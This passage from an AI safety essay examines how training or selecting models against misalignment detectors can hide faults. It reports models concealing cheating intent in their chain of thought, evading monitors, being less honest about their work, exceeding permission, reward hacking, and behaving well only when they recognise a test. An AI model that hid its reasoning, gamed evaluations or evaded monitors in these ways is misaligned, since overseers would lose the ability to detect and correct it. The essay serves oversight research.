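Finally, it could take away reward whenever the tool flags the reasoning. If the answer key is still wrong, 300 still earns the reward and only the remark about it loses reward, so the model can keep the full reward by dropping the remark. This use applies by far the most pressure, because training applies the penalty over an enormous number of attempts and adjusts the weights each time.

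### Choosing the best of eight runs

The pressure from choosing among versions has a simple upper limit. Suppose one version in 1,000 would have a fault that the tool can't see, and the developer trains eight versions and picks one. The chance that the chosen version has a hidden fault can't exceed the chance that any of the eight has one, which is at most eight in 1,000. One bit of selection is enough to double the probability of an outcome, so choosing among eight versions applies at most

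log₂ 8 = 3 bits

Three bits can't make a very rare kind of hidden fault common, but they matter more if hidden faults are already fairly common. Suppose 80% of versions are faulty, and the tool flags 90% of the faulty ones and none of the sound ones. The developer picks at random among the unflagged versions, and releases nothing if all eight are flagged.

| | One version, chosen at random | Best of eight |
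|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 66% |
| Faulty, with no flags | 8% | 27% |
| Faulty and flagged | 72% | Never released |
| Nothing to release | – | 7% |

Choosing by flags is clearly worthwhile here because it more than triples the chance of getting a sound model, though it raises the chance of a hidden fault by the same factor. Of the versions without flags, 8/28 (29%) are faulty, however many versions the developer trained.

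An outsider who sees only the released version could badly underestimate the risk of a hidden fault. If they assumed that just 10% of versions are faulty, they would put that risk at about 1%. The rejected versions are evidence that faults are much more common, so hiding those versions makes the clean result look better than it is.

OpenAI made a choice of this kind in September 2026 when it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to push ahead without permission. OpenAI hopes to run more reinforcement learning on the same base model. If the second attempt passes the same tests, OpenAI will have applied at most one bit of selection, which is very little.

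The bits add up when each round starts from the previous round's winner. Ten rounds of choosing the best of eight could apply up to 30 bits, enough to make a one-in-a-billion outcome likely. Rewarding a model for producing no flags is more like repeated selection than a single choice, because each adjustment builds on the earlier ones.

### What OpenAI has found in its reasoning models

The best-known evidence concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a second model could catch cheating on programming tasks much better if it read the chain of thought as well as the actions. They then made the second model's verdict part of the first model's reward in training. A little of this pressure helped, but with too much, the first model kept cheating and its chain of thought no longer revealed an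 intent to cheat.

OpenAI has since aimed to keep the chain of thought away from the graders that set rewards, but Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that graders had access to it during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Anthropic made the same mistake when training Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, exposing the chain of thought in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

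OpenAI's own account, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, says the evidence made the company less concerned about these particular incidents, and Redwood mostly agrees with the analysis. That is reassuring about accidents, in which graders could see the reasoning but nobody had set out to penalise it. OpenAI still expects enough pressure on the chain of thought to make it less useful for monitoring, and it has kept its policy.

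The signal can also weaken without anyone deliberately training against it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI pushed it to do so. OpenAI saw no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

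OpenAI does not blame this decline on training against monitors, and there are other possible causes. A more capable model may need to write down less of its reasoning. Astra also has a new architecture, a looped transformer. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), the architecture alarmed several safety experts, mainly because they feared other companies would follow OpenAI and take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

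One result in the same overview is hard to interpret for this reason. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Leaving false alarms aside, suppose Sol had 1,000 faults and the monitor caught 80% of them, giving 800 flags. Astra's 400 flags could then mean that it had 500 faults and the monitor caught 80% of them, or that it had 1,000 and the monitor caught 40%.

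OpenAI concludes that Astra is better aligned, and its other evidence includes tests of whether the model stays within its authorised scope. The reduced monitorability also appeared mostly when OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so recall on ordinary coding tasks may not have fallen. But the number of flags can't show whether Astra is better aligned without a separate estimate of recall for each model.

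### Whether to keep the tools for audits

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, sets out one side of the debate in *Putting up Bumpers* (2025). He wants developers to build several largely independent ways of detecting misalignment and to use them mainly for auditing. If one of them flags possible misalignment, the developer returns to an earlier point in training, tries something different and checks again.

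Readers of Steinhardt's essay on oversight assistants accepted that a model will learn less about the tools, and find them harder to deceive, if developers use them only for audits. But they thought this would give up much of the tools' value, because good oversight during training could stop a model from becoming deceptive, while an audit can only discover that it already has.

The two sides differ less than they seem to, because Bowman's plan also involves some selection. A developer that retrains until the alarms stop is choosing a version by its flags. If it takes 20 attempts, it has applied up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of selection. That is tiny compared with putting the alarms into the reward, so the plan keeps most of its advantage, provided that the attempts start from before the fault appeared.

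Steinhardt mostly agreed with the concern about training against the tools. He also questioned whether rewarding and punishing outputs is the right way to align models in the long run, and compared it to electroshock therapy. He would rather understand which training data leads to which behaviour. That preference favours repairing the training itself, which both sides seem to accept. Anthropic did some of this repair when its feature monitoring exposed problems in Claude Mythos Preview's training.

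According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 29 September 2026, recommends that developers review and clean their training data and tune graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment. It also recommends that automated graders not see the chain of thought. The developer would therefore train against bad actions and keep the reasoning as a separate source of evidence.

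Penalising only the actions is sensible, but it doesn't fully shield the reasoning from training. The same weights produce both, so penalising an action may also change how the model reasons about it. This approach also misses faults that the actions don't reveal. If the model answers "300" and this matches an incorrect answer key, a grader that sees only the answer has nothing to penalise.

Experiments on planted behaviours give some idea of how other signals would hold up under training. In AuditBench, penalising models for confessing left their planted behaviours in place and made the models harder to audit. Keenan and colleagues' tests of internal tools are more encouraging, because they show that training against one tool doesn't have to ruin every other tool. On a small model trained to make its activations look normal, Mahalanobis distance did poorly, but their own detector, which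 doesn't rely on activations, still worked.

Training against one detector would probably ruin a similar one. Johnston and colleagues' activation-based detectors tended to fail together, so if a developer trained against one and kept another for audits, the second would add little. A developer that wants to use some tools in training should keep at least one that works differently out of training, and check in advance that it doesn't miss the same faults as the others.

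When the developer can find the cause of a flag, the best use of the flag is to fix that cause. Putting flags into the reward is hardest to justify when the tool is also the main evidence that the model is safe, because the tool's report could then be clean whether or not training had fixed the problem.

### When the model can recognise a test

A model can also produce fewer flags by behaving well only when it seems to be in a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did to some extent. The tools may work perfectly on every transcript they examine and still miss what the model does in real use.

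Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in about 6% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, significantly more than earlier models. Anthropic concludes that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". It tested this with three probes, built from contrasting prompts about such things as being tested or monitored, and by asking Sonnet 5 at the end of each transcript how likely it was that the transcript came from a test. For each measure, Anthropic calculated how often an audit transcript scored higher than a real Claude Code session by its own staff.

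Both measures were best at picking out conversations in which the auditor had invented everything, including the results of the model's tool use. Neither worked on every kind of audit:

- When Anthropic built audits from real sessions, the probes could not tell them from the real sessions, but the model's own ratings could to some extent.
- When it invented the scenario but let the model use real tools in an isolated computer, the model's own ratings could not tell the audits from real use.

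Some of this disagreement comes from comparing the audits built from real sessions with transcripts that Sonnet 5 had not written. Those transcripts scored higher on the probes, and lower on the model's own ratings, than sessions it had written. Probes may also respond to something other than awareness of a test, and a rating given afterwards may not reflect what the model represented at the time. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

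The results suggest that tests are more convincing when they are built from real sessions. Anthropic points out that this isn't always possible, because some high-stakes situations have no real transcript to start from. Those are often the situations an overseer most wants to test.

Selecting versions by their flags is riskier when models can recognise tests. If a developer trains eight versions and one is unusually good at recognising tests, that version may well have the fewest flags. Checking for test awareness helps, and OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking it and setting thresholds that block further progress. But if the developer measures awareness by what the model writes, the threshold favours versions that recognise tests and don't mention it. A probe avoids this problem only while the developer isn't also choosing versions by the probe's score.

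The model may also think about oversight during ordinary tasks. OpenAI published part of a chain of thought in which a model was told not to write code. It considered whether anyone would know if it did, decided that they could inspect its work, and obeyed. A reviewer who saw only the result would have counted this as a success. The reasoning shows that the model obeyed partly because it believed somebody could check. A developer that penalised such reasoning might lose the only sign of that motive.

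### What a developer would have to record

Someone outside the company can't tell how a developer used a tool by looking at the tool's final results. To judge whether a lack of flags is still independent evidence, they would need a record of the following:

- **Every use of each tool.** The record should give the tool's version, when the developer first ran it, and whether the results led to repairs, influenced the choice of a version or affected the reward.
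- **Every version the developer considered.** This includes abandoned ones, with the number of flags on each and the rule for choosing between them. Without the failures, nobody can estimate how common faults were before the selection.
- **What the graders could see.** The developer should log the share of training episodes in which a grader had access to the chain of thought or to a tool's output. Good intentions aren't enough here, since OpenAI discovered its accidental grading only after building an automated system to look for it.
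- **What each repair changed.** If the developer corrected an answer key because of one tool's flags, it should report whether a different measure of the fault also improved.
- **The tool's recall over time.** The developer could plant the same faults in copies of an early version and the final one, then compare how many the tool finds. If recall has dropped from 80% to 40%, half as many flags is no evidence of improvement. Similar recall on planted faults would be some reassurance, though natural faults may have become harder to detect in ways that planted ones have not.
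- **How realistic the tests were.** Outsiders need to know which transcripts came from invented scenarios, which from real sessions, and how well the model could tell each kind from real use.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment. The results would supply part of this record if the company published them each time. Its training guidelines also recommend keeping transcripts in storage that nobody can edit. The developer could keep the record of how it used its tools in the same storage, so that it couldn't quietly leave out the attempts that went badly.

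The most useful entry in the record would report the result of a tool the developer had never used on the model. The developer could name the tool in advance, finish training, choose a version, and only then run the tool and publish the result. If the result is bad, the developer can retrain the model and use the tool again, but the next clean result will be slightly weaker evidence, and the record should state how many attempts came before it.
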